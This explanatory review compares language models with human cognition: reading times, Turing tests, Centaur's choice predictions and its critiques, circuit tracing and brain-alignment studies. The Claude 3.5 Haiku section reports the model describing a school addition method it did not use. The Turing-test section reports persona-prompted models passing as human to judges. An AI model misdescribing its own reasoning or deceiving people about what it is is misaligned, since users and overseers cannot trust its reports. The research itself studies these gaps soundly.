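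Earlier research on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, found that their fit to reading times peaks after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens and then declines. Michaelov and Levy (2026) study these models in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* and propose that reading speed depends mainly on very simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Language models learn these statistics before more complex ones.

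To test this, they used eye-tracking data from 470 people who had read 55 passages, and counted how often words and sequences of words occur in six large text collections. Reading times correlated most strongly with the frequency of single words and with the probability of a word given the one before. Probabilities based on longer sequences fitted progressively worse. The Pythia models generally fitted reading times best at the point in training when their predictions were closest to those from the simple counts.

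Michaelov and Levy also explain why eye movements might depend on such crude predictions. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start preparing each eye movement well before it happens. Michaelov and Levy estimate that readers often have to decide when to leave a word before they have fully worked out how the previous word fits into the sentence. If so, a model that makes full use of the context is using information that readers haven't processed in time to guide their eye movements.

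The evidence is correlational, and Michaelov and Levy do not claim that word counts explain everything about reading. In the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted, and have to start again when they reach "ran". Counts of word pairs would not predict this delay, because "deer ran" is not an unusual pair. The surprisal that language models assign to "ran" can reflect the difficulty, but it predicts too short a delay. Researchers calculate the prediction by estimating from ordinary sentences how much reading time each unit of surprisal adds, then applying that rate to "ran". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) uses this method to investigate why the predictions are too low. Models can therefore use more context than readers do for ordinary words, and still underestimate the difficulty of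 misleading sentences.

### Passing for human in conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether machines could pass for human in a written conversation. In the standard version of his test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, who served as judges and human conversation partners. Each conversation lasted five minutes. Some models received only instructions about the test, while others also received a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations.

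The table shows how often judges picked each model as the human, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026).

| Model | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, without persona | 15 minutes, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

For comparison, judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time in the short conversations and 17 per cent in the long ones.

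Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges pick it as the human at least 50 per cent of the time, but a rate above that does not mean a closer match. If a model wrote exactly as people do, judges could only guess and would pick it half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of conversations, so the two must have differed in ways that judges noticed and took as signs that the model was the human.

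The judges mostly made small talk, asking about the other party's day, opinions and feelings. They tended to believe they were talking to a person if the other party made typos, didn't know something or answered directly and informally. The researchers had instructed the model to do much of this in the persona prompt. Excerpts in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* include instructions to spell badly, write mostly in lowercase and never use a full sentence where a word or two would do. The researchers had therefore supplied part of the knowledge of what makes a writer seem human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

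Judges may fail to tell a model's text from a person's because the texts don't differ, or because the judges overlook the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate these two explanations. People and models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw a story with one human and one machine answer and had to say which was which. The experiments, which tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, involved 3,824 people.

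The researchers measured the judges' performance with $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling the answers apart. For people, $d'$ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick out the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick out the human one. But a simple statistical classifier using only features such as length, punctuation and typing errors still identified the source correctly 92.5 per cent of the time for GPT-5, compared with 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself was a much better judge than people were, with a $d'$ of about 2 on both tasks. So GPT-5's answers were closer to human answers than GPT-4's, but people had difficulty largely because they missed differences that were still there. These results are for written answers to set questions and do not carry over directly to free conversation.

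Spoken conversation is harder for machines to imitate. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken dialogue systems. Human judges classified 73 per cent of all dialogues correctly, and 84 per cent of those between a person and a machine.

A model can also resemble people in one part of its response and differ in another. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes an experiment in which 50 people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models' verdicts were often similar to people's, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people appealed to outside facts, past events and their own experience. Quattrociocchi concludes that the models reach their verdicts in a way that bears no resemblance to human reasoning. The experiment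 supports only the narrower claim that the justifications differ, because a person's or a model's justification may not accurately describe how they reached the verdict.

### Do better models match people better?

Binz and colleagues compared several generations of Qwen models on Psych-201. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but instruction tuning also reduced their accuracy more. The average $d$ between the base models and their instruction-tuned versions was 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Newer post-training methods therefore lose more of the base model's match with people, though new assistants do not necessarily predict people worse than old ones, because the base models they start from have improved. Other developers' models may have changed differently.

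As base models get better at predicting text, they predict people's choices better but their reading times worse, because the two measures depend on different abilities. To predict someone's choice between two lotteries, a model has to interpret the instructions, keep track of what has happened in the session and account for how people tend to choose. A weak model fails to interpret the instructions, so a more capable one can do much better. Predicting reading times for an ordinary sentence requires none of this, and extra information learned in training mainly helps a model predict words that readers do not. Post-training seems to reduce the match on both measures, since an earlier study that Binz and colleagues cite found that base models also predict reading times better than their instruction-tuned versions.

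Machine output is becoming harder to tell from human output, as Zhao and colleagues found for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, across three language and three vision tasks. This is compatible with a growing post-training gap on Psych-201, because passing for human, like writing, takes only one plausible response, while Psych-201 tests the probabilities that a model gives to what people actually did. An assistant that can play a careless young person on request may still put too much probability on the correct answer when predicting what someone will do.

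Language models therefore match people's behaviour only partially. The match is good enough for short written conversations, and for choices in experiments it improves as base models improve. Models capture differences between individuals poorly, and their match to the timing of human reading declines once they become too good at predicting text. Emulation requires behaviour to match as well as internal steps, so current models fall short of it in these last two areas.

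## When a model predicts people's choices, what information is it using?

A model that predicts people's choices may be using the same information they used, such as the options on offer and the rewards so far, or it may be relying on something else in the transcript, such as a participant's habit of pressing the same key. It could score well either way. Most of the research on this question concerns Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They see it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

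### How Centaur learned from experiments

Centaur was trained on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments are written out as transcripts, as they are in the dataset's successor, Psych-201. In one experiment, people choose between slot machines and see how many points they win or lose. In another, they choose between 3 points for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4 points. In others, they judge whether a letter matches the one shown two letters earlier, or predict the weather from a set of tarot cards.

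Binz and colleagues started from Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B. Adjusting all 70 billion parameters would have taken a lot of computing power, so they left these unchanged and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. Most of a network's parameters sit in large matrices, and a layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by such a matrix, $W$. With an adapter, the layer's output becomes

$$Wx + BAx.$$

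The matrix $A$ condenses the input into a few values, and $B$ expands these into a vector as long as the layer's usual output. The rank is the number of values in between, which was eight for Centaur. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If a layer turns 8,192 numbers into 8,192 others, $W$ has about 67 million parameters, while $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072. Across the whole network, the adapters added roughly 105 million parameters, an increase of 0.15 per cent, so Centaur still depends on Llama for almost all its information about language and the world. Training the adapters took about five days on a single graphics processor.

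Centaur was trained only to predict participants' responses, and it could use anything earlier in the transcript to do so, including the instructions, the stimuli the participant saw, the feedback and the participant's earlier choices.

### Predicting new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the other 10 per cent. They compared it with Llama and with cognitive models, each designed for one kind of task. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihoods.

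| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur gave held-out participants' actual choices an average probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. Among the experiments with a cognitive model for comparison, Centaur did better in all but one. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) points out that this kind of comparison puts cognitive models at a disadvantage. Researchers normally fit a cognitive model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest. Here the cognitive models had to predict people they had never been fitted to, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier in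 the transcript.

In the original task, the participant picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. The new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The task with a third option extended slot-machine experiments that had two. Psych-101 included slot-machine tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model transferred badly, scoring only slightly better than 1.10, the score for random guessing among three options.

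The logic questions came from an American law school admission test, and Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. According to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to do well on the questions that people got right and fail on those that people found hard. In another study, participants had to predict players' moves in simple economic games. People can learn to predict human players but struggle with an artificial player whose moves have matching statistics. Centaur shared this weakness, predicting the human players' moves with 64 per cent accuracy and the artificial player's with 35 per cent.

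Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, the preprint of the same study, also examined how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, response times rise in a straight line with the uncertainty of the response, measured by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x).$$

If a model gives two options 50 per cent each, the entropy is 0.693, and if it gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.325. Hick's law predicts a slower response in the first case. The team found that a regression based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in nearly 4 million response times, compared with 40 per cent using Llama's entropies and 38 per cent using the cognitive models'. These percentages include differences that the regression estimated separately for groups in the data, so entropy alone explains less.

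The brain data came from 94 people who were scanned while doing the two-stage choice task, with either a magic-carpet or an abstract cover story. Binz and colleagues tried to predict this brain activity from the vectors inside each model. Centaur's vectors predicted it better than Llama's, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. This correlation does not show that the model and the brain compute in the same way.

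On the new tasks in Psych-201, Centaur outperformed its base model by an average $d$ of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Binz and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of substantial generalization.

### How earlier choices give away the next one

Suppose someone playing two slot machines repeats their previous choice 85 per cent of the time. A model that uses only the last choice, and gives a repeat a probability of 0.85, scores 0.423 on average, much better than the 0.693 for random guessing (lower is better). It does this without any information about the rewards or the rules.

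The person may still be responding to the rewards. If they stay with a machine because it pays well, their choices reflect the payouts, so a model that uses only the choices indirectly uses information about the payouts. Habits unrelated to the task, such as favouring one key or alternating between two, also make choices predictable. A cognitive model that describes only how people learn from rewards will miss these habits, so a language model can predict choices more accurately without modelling the task any better.

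Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment in which one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap without warning after 50 trials. A participant might pick the first machine for 55 trials, notice the change and pick the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts that the participant will repeat their last choice would be wrong only once in 99 predictions, but it would miss the participant's switch, which is what the experiment was designed to study.

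### Removing the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still outperformed task-specific cognitive models when its prompt included the choice history but no psychological task. In other tasks, it underperformed when the prompt included the task but no choice history. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

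*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) used the four tasks on which Centaur had captured people's behaviour best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. They see a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, then press I to plant it or J to reject it. Afterwards they learn how many points they got and, if they rejected the tree, how many they would have got by planting it.

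Liu and Ding made three altered versions of the transcripts. The first omitted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did. The second kept only the keypresses. The third kept the record but replaced the instructions with a false rule that the model should always output J at the double angle brackets that mark a response. A model that obeyed this rule would fit the human choices very badly.

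Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions and with the false rule. Given only the keypresses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that Centaur resembled a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. A normal test will not expose these tricks if the training and test data contain the same cues.

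Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong, although Live Science reported that it "continued to choose the correct answers". This measure makes the result with the false rule harder to interpret. In the altered transcripts, the rule comes before a record of someone who repeatedly breaks it, so anyone asked to predict that person's next keypress would soon disregard the rule. The result shows that Centaur does not treat instructions as commands, but it was never trained to.

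Deleting the instructions is also a weak test of whether Centaur uses information about the task, because much of that information remains. A reader of the gardening transcripts could work out from the trees and the points what the participant was trying to do. Liu and Ding added the false rule partly because they recognised this problem. The keypress test avoids the problem and provides the best evidence that Centaur takes a shortcut. On two tasks, Centaur beat cognitive models designed for those tasks using only the pattern of keypresses.

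Centaur nevertheless predicted people's choices significantly better with the original transcripts than with any of the altered ones, so it uses some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. They suggest that it may predict better with the originals partly because these resemble the texts it was trained on. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took part in neither study, told Live Science that Liu and Ding's work shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the broader programme.

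Good predictions on new tasks do not establish what information a model is using, because a person's tendency to repeat choices can help the model as much in a new slot-machine experiment as in a familiar one. Good predictions on the logic questions are harder to explain this way, since a participant's answer to one question gives little indication of which option they will pick for the next.

### Masking what people saw

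Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on far more tasks, though with eight of their own models rather than Centaur. They fine-tuned these models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, but the largest has only 14 billion parameters. Their analysis covers 27 experiments in which earlier trials may affect later ones.

They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli, feedback and choice history, then removed information in steps. In the masked version, a minimal instruction listed the possible responses, and general phrases replaced the details of what participants saw. A small white triangle became "a shape", and a reward became "some points". The text kept its layout, so a model that relied only on that layout and the sequence of choices should still have predicted people's choices. The last version kept only the minimal instruction and the choices.

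Oh and Gobet calculated how much of a model's predictive ability survived each change. With $k$ options, blind guessing scores $\ln k$, so they defined retention as

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score with the altered text}}{\ln k - \text{score with the original text}}.$$

Suppose a model scores 0.493 on a task with two options, which is 0.2 better than the 0.693 it would get by guessing. If its score worsens to 0.593 when part of the text is missing, it has kept half its advantage and $R$ is 0.5. If its score worsens to 0.713, it is doing worse than guessing and $R$ is −0.1.

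| Text given to the model | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and feedback also masked | −0.12 |
| Minimal instruction and choices only | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions made the models' predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found with Centaur. Masking the stimuli and feedback eliminated their remaining advantage over blind guessing. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7 per cent of the total loss to this masking, 12.5 per cent to removing the instructions and 11.7 per cent to removing the remaining text around the choices. They call the 75.7 per cent "learned information", but it includes whatever the base model could already do as well as what fine-tuning added, because the calculation compares each model with blind guessing.

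A model that lost all useful information could still get a retention of 0 by giving every option the same probability. Negative retention means that the model gave too much probability to the wrong options. The fine-tuned models were never trained on masked transcripts, so part of the measured loss may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the missing information. The results still show that these models use more than choice history and layout. They do not rule out useful information in the choice history, since another model trained on choices alone might extract more from it.

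Results also differed between tasks. In 18 of the 27 experiments, predictions got worse at every step. In five others, the order changed only between versions where the models already did no better than chance. In the remaining four, it changed in more meaningful ways.

Oh and Gobet also tested whether the models respond to the order of trials only when it matters. In one experiment, 768 participants saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent and there was no feedback, so the order of earlier sets should not affect the next choice. In the other, 1,295 participants chose between smaller and larger amounts of money at different times. The procedure adjusted each offer based on the previous answer, to find the point at which the person found both options equally attractive. Shuffling these trials produces a sequence of offers that the procedure could never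 have generated.

For each prediction, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. The fine-tuned models' probabilities barely changed for the odd-one-out task but did change for the money task. One would expect this if the models had learned how each task works. The odd-one-out result is less informative than it looks, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would also be unaffected by their order. Oh and Gobet had only one suitable experiment with independent trials.

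### Why both sets of findings can be true

The two sides used different standards. Xie and Zhu, and Liu and Ding, asked whether Centaur could still beat a cognitive model after removing information. Oh and Gobet asked how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained after the removal. Suppose that on a task with four options, where lower scores are better, guessing scores 1.386, a cognitive model 1.00 and a language model 0.50. If the language model scores 0.90 with the keypresses alone, it still beats the cognitive model but has lost about 45 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

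The choice of tasks also matters. Liu and Ding picked the four on which Centaur did best. If it did well there partly because the choice histories were unusually informative, these tasks would make the shortcut look more important than it generally is. Oh and Gobet found that choice history alone preserves accuracy on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

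Models fine-tuned on Psych-101 therefore seem to use different information in different tasks. They depend least on the instructions, since the record of the session often makes the task clear. In some slot-machine tasks, they get much of their accuracy from past choices. In other tasks, their predictions depend on what participants saw and what feedback they got. This rules out the claim that such models rely only on choice history in general, but they may still use a shortcut in the tasks where critics found one. It is less certain how far these findings apply to Centaur itself, because nobody has run Oh and Gobet's full set of tests on the 70-billion-parameter model.

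### Running Centaur as a participant

In the tests so far, the model predicts one choice at a time and then sees what the person did. Researchers can also let the model take part in an experiment by itself, so that it makes each choice, receives the feedback and continues from its own record. A model that mostly predicts that people will repeat their last choice should fail this test, because it no longer sees a person switch to a different option.

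Binz and colleagues ran Centaur in this way on the horizon task. Participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. With six free choices, trying the less familiar machine is worthwhile because participants can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did. In the spaceship task, its simulated participants varied in their learning strategies much as real participants do.

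Namazova and colleagues got a different result for the horizon task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did. But when it played by itself, its choices did not differ between games with one free choice and games with six in the way people's do. Unlike people, it also did not pick the better machine more often as a round went on. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the conflict, since a player can earn a typical number of points overall without improving over the round as people do. But both studies were meant to test exploration, and neither explains why their results disagree.

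Centaur also did poorly in the experiment where the odds swap after 50 trials. It often responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine until the end. A post-trained version of Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but came closer to the expected pattern when it played by itself. Namazova and colleagues compared the models with a simulated learner rather than with recorded human choices, though they note that people and animals switch a few trials after such a change.

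The last test was a card-sorting task that was not in Psych-101. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck with a wrong rule and abandoned a correct one much more often than people did. A cognitive model with four parameters predicted human choices better than Centaur did, and the choices it generated were more like people's.

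Centaur may sometimes get stuck on one machine because it relies on earlier choices. When it predicts a person's choices, the transcript shows when that person switches machines, and Centaur can then predict that they will stay with the new one. When it plays alone, an early run of identical choices can make it increasingly likely to repeat that choice. Namazova and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for Centaur abandoning correct rules in the card task.

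A related problem, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, is that Centaur lacks basic limits of human cognition and behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when given absurd instructions or simple experimental manipulations. For example, people can usually repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, while a language model can look back at every digit in its input. Fine-tuning can teach it to predict the errors people make in a familiar memory test, but nothing in its design forces it to make similar errors in an unfamiliar one. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol whose group also tested Centaur, called the model "absurd" in a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025).

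Centaur's creators did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study before the site's article appeared. Three of them, Akshay Jagadish, Thomas Griffiths and Eric Schulz, later addressed the criticism in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). Their co-authors included Younes Strittmatter, who had worked with Namazova. The researchers accept that Centaur diverges from people in places, but argue that it can still help psychologists find theories that hold for people.

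To test this, they used an automated system in which language models propose theories and design experiments to decide between them. Centaur took the place of the participants, choosing between two products rated on up to five features, some of which were more reliable guides to quality than others. The system started with two well-known theories. In one, people decide by the most reliable feature on which the products differ, and in the other, they choose the product that is better on more features. After each round of experiments, the system revised the theory that fitted Centaur's choices less well.

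After 25 rounds, Jagadish and colleagues tested the two final theories against people's choices in ten experiments that the system had not used to develop them. The theories' predictions of how often people would choose a given product were typically off by about 14 and 18 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the theories the system had started with. Theories that the same system had developed from human choices were off by about 13 points, but those choices came from these same ten experiments.

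Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulated participant can help researchers choose between theories as long as it resembles people where the theories make different predictions, even if it is inaccurate elsewhere. They also point out that the product task suited Centaur because it was close to tasks in Psych-101, gave no feedback, and had independent trials, so the problems with sequences of choices that Namazova and colleagues had found could not arise. They recommend switching to human participants once the experiments move away from Centaur's training data or the competing theories start to make similar predictions.

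## Do language models work inside as people do?

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when a user asks for the sum of 36 and 59. If the user then asks how it got there, it describes the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the network's computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found a different method.

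### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

The network adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer, going from "add something near 57" to "add something near 36 to something near 60", then to "the sum is near 92". The other path works only with the last digits. It detects the 6 and the 9 and looks up that their sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

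Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model, like many people, has memorised the sums of single digits. But someone who uses the school method reaches a state in which they have worked out the last digit and still have to carry a 1. The traced circuit has no counterpart to that state, so the two procedures are not strongly equivalent. However, this compares the model with the textbook method, not with records of how people add in their heads. A person who estimates "somewhere in the nineties" and then works out the last digit is adding more like the model than like the textbook.

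The model's explanation could not have produced the answer, because it came afterwards. The researchers also traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation and found the same features active as when it was given only the sum. They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, while the circuit that does them formed separately as training adjusted its parameters. If a model wrote out the carrying before it answered, those steps could help produce the answer, because they would be part of its input.

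### How researchers trace a circuit

A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it typically takes part in many unrelated computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a substitute for part of the network, which replaces the neurons with many more "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

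Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition, they gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then worked backwards from the answer to find which features had raised its probability and which earlier features had activated those. A diagram of these links is called an attribution graph.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, the researchers suppress or replace some features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore used the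 state to find the capital, as a person might, although the graph also showed a shortcut that bypassed the state.

The test for addition used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicts that the volume is from 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. The feature that looks up 6 + 9 was active here too, though the text doesn't present a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This confirms that the lookup step helps determine the last digit, but it doesn't test the path that estimates the sum's size.

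Some traced circuits look more human than the one for addition. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when researchers did this at the line break. People writing verse also often choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

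Such cases show that a model's steps can resemble a person's, but not how often they do. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are the successes. Even for these, they say, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined.

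### Fitting model activity to brain recordings

Researchers can't swap features in and out of a human brain, so they compare models with recordings of brain activity instead. In one common method, people listen to a text while electrodes or a scanner record their brains. The researchers run the same text through a model and take the vector that one of its layers holds for each word. They then fit a linear formula,

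$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

in which the $x$'s are the numbers in the vector and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted activity at one place in the brain. They choose the weights $w$ that work best for part of the text and test the formula on the rest. The better the predictions correlate with the recorded activity, the more "aligned" the layer is with that part of the brain.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Are Surprised by How Closely the Brain Resembles AI* (2026) describes a study led by Ariel Goldstein of the Hebrew University. People listened to a thirty-minute podcast, and the team used layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 to predict their brain activity. Early layers best predicted the early response to a word, and deeper layers the later response. According to SigmaLive's *Νέα μελέτη*, a Greek report on the study, the recordings came from nine patients with epilepsy who had electrodes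 directly on the brain. In Broca's area, a region important for language, a layer's depth correlated at 0.85 with the time at which it best predicted brain activity. Goldstein takes this to mean that brains and models build up meaning in a similar sequence.

The fits also carry over between languages. In *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) studied multilingual models and speakers of 21 languages. Formulas fitted to some of the languages predicted brain responses in others without further training. This would be hard to explain if the fits reflected only the sound or spelling of particular words.

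But a good fit is weak evidence that the brain and the model take the same steps. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to rare words, and a model's vectors also record how rare a word is. The formula will give large weights to the numbers that record rarity and predict the region's responses well. Yet the brain might be working harder to retrieve the meaning of a rare word, while the model is lowering the probability that the word will appear again. The fit shows only that a linear formula can extract some of the same information from both systems.

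Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, list findings that justify this caution. Some studies got high correlations from the vectors of networks that had never been trained. Others shuffled the words of each sentence, which destroys its structure, and found that the fit fell only modestly. An analysis with better controls attributed most of what such models explain to the rate at which words arrived and to fixed word vectors, which ignore context.

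### Removing the parts that resemble the brain

Even if part of a model resembles the brain, that part may not be necessary for the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested whether it is in 17 language models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They began with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

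People completed patterns by looking at seven icons in an arrangement such as AAABAAA and choosing the eighth, which here is B. The models received the same patterns as words or symbols, after three solved examples. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which participants wore EEG caps, which record voltages on the scalp, while a camera tracked their eyes. The team averaged the voltages from 17 electrodes at the front of the head at each moment in the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze settled on an icon. They then averaged over trials and people to get one waveform for each pattern.

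Pinier and colleagues compared the eight patterns in pairs, 28 in all. For each pair, they measured how much the waveforms differed in shape and how much a head's outputs differed. A head got a high brain score if its outputs were similar for patterns that evoked similar signals in people. This technique, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights.

A second score measured how much each head contributes to the right answer. The researchers scrambled the symbols in a prompt to remove the pattern, then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, the head must carry information that the model uses. Researchers call the heads with the largest effects "function vector" heads. A third score identified "concept" heads, whose outputs represent the abstract pattern in the same way whether the prompt is in English, German or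 symbols.

The first two scores were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if both put the heads in the same order, averaged 0.017 and never exceeded 0.077. Pinier and colleagues then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number of heads at random.

| Heads switched off first | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads off at that point |
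|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Switching off the function vector heads would be expected to do the most damage, because the researchers had chosen them for their effect on the answer. The comparison with random heads is more informative. Switching off the brain-like heads did more damage than switching off random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-like heads contribute something. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) therefore simplifies when it reports that models could still solve the puzzle without them.

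One recurring type of brain-like head attended to the symbol that differed from the rest, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, heads of this type tended to attend to the positions where people looked longest. Yet removing them did less harm on average than removing random heads. In five of the eight patterns the odd symbol is also the right answer, so people may have looked at it because it was different or because it was the answer.

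The human data also have limits. The EEG signal may reflect how people inspected the icons or how hard they found a pattern, and nobody has shown that it comes from the brain activity that produces their answers. Other electrodes or a brain scanner might have picked out different attention heads. Pinier and colleagues also cite two studies that found closer links. In one, the parts of a model that respond to language were important for its performance and more brain-like than random parts. In the other, training a model to be worse at predicting brain activity also made it worse at other tasks. Pinier and colleagues argue that these findings need not conflict with theirs, since the methods and targets differ.

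### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that only averages a sentence's word vectors can't tell them apart. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) uses this pair to introduce an experiment in which Fodor and colleagues tested whether language models and brains register the difference in the same way.

Thirty people read 108 longer sentences in a powerful MRI scanner. The sentences were in six groups of 18. Each group started from a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", which the researchers altered by adding, replacing or exchanging parts. *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026) gives an example with the parts exchanged, in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

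Fodor and colleagues compared the similarity of the brain responses to each pair of sentences with the similarity of the sentences' vectors in several models. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain, which is unsurprising because most pairs differ in their words. The 918 pairs within a group are the harder test because their sentences share most of their words. For these pairs, the table gives the models' correlations with activity in the brain's language regions, and with about 500 people's online ratings of how similar the sentences were in meaning.

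| Model | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The language models' correlation with the brain is slightly negative because they rated sentences whose roles had been swapped as too similar. The last model in the table, which keeps a separate vector for each role, such as who acts and what they act on, had the highest correlation. All the correlations are small, partly because brain scans are noisy, but the gap between this model and the language models is far larger than chance would explain.

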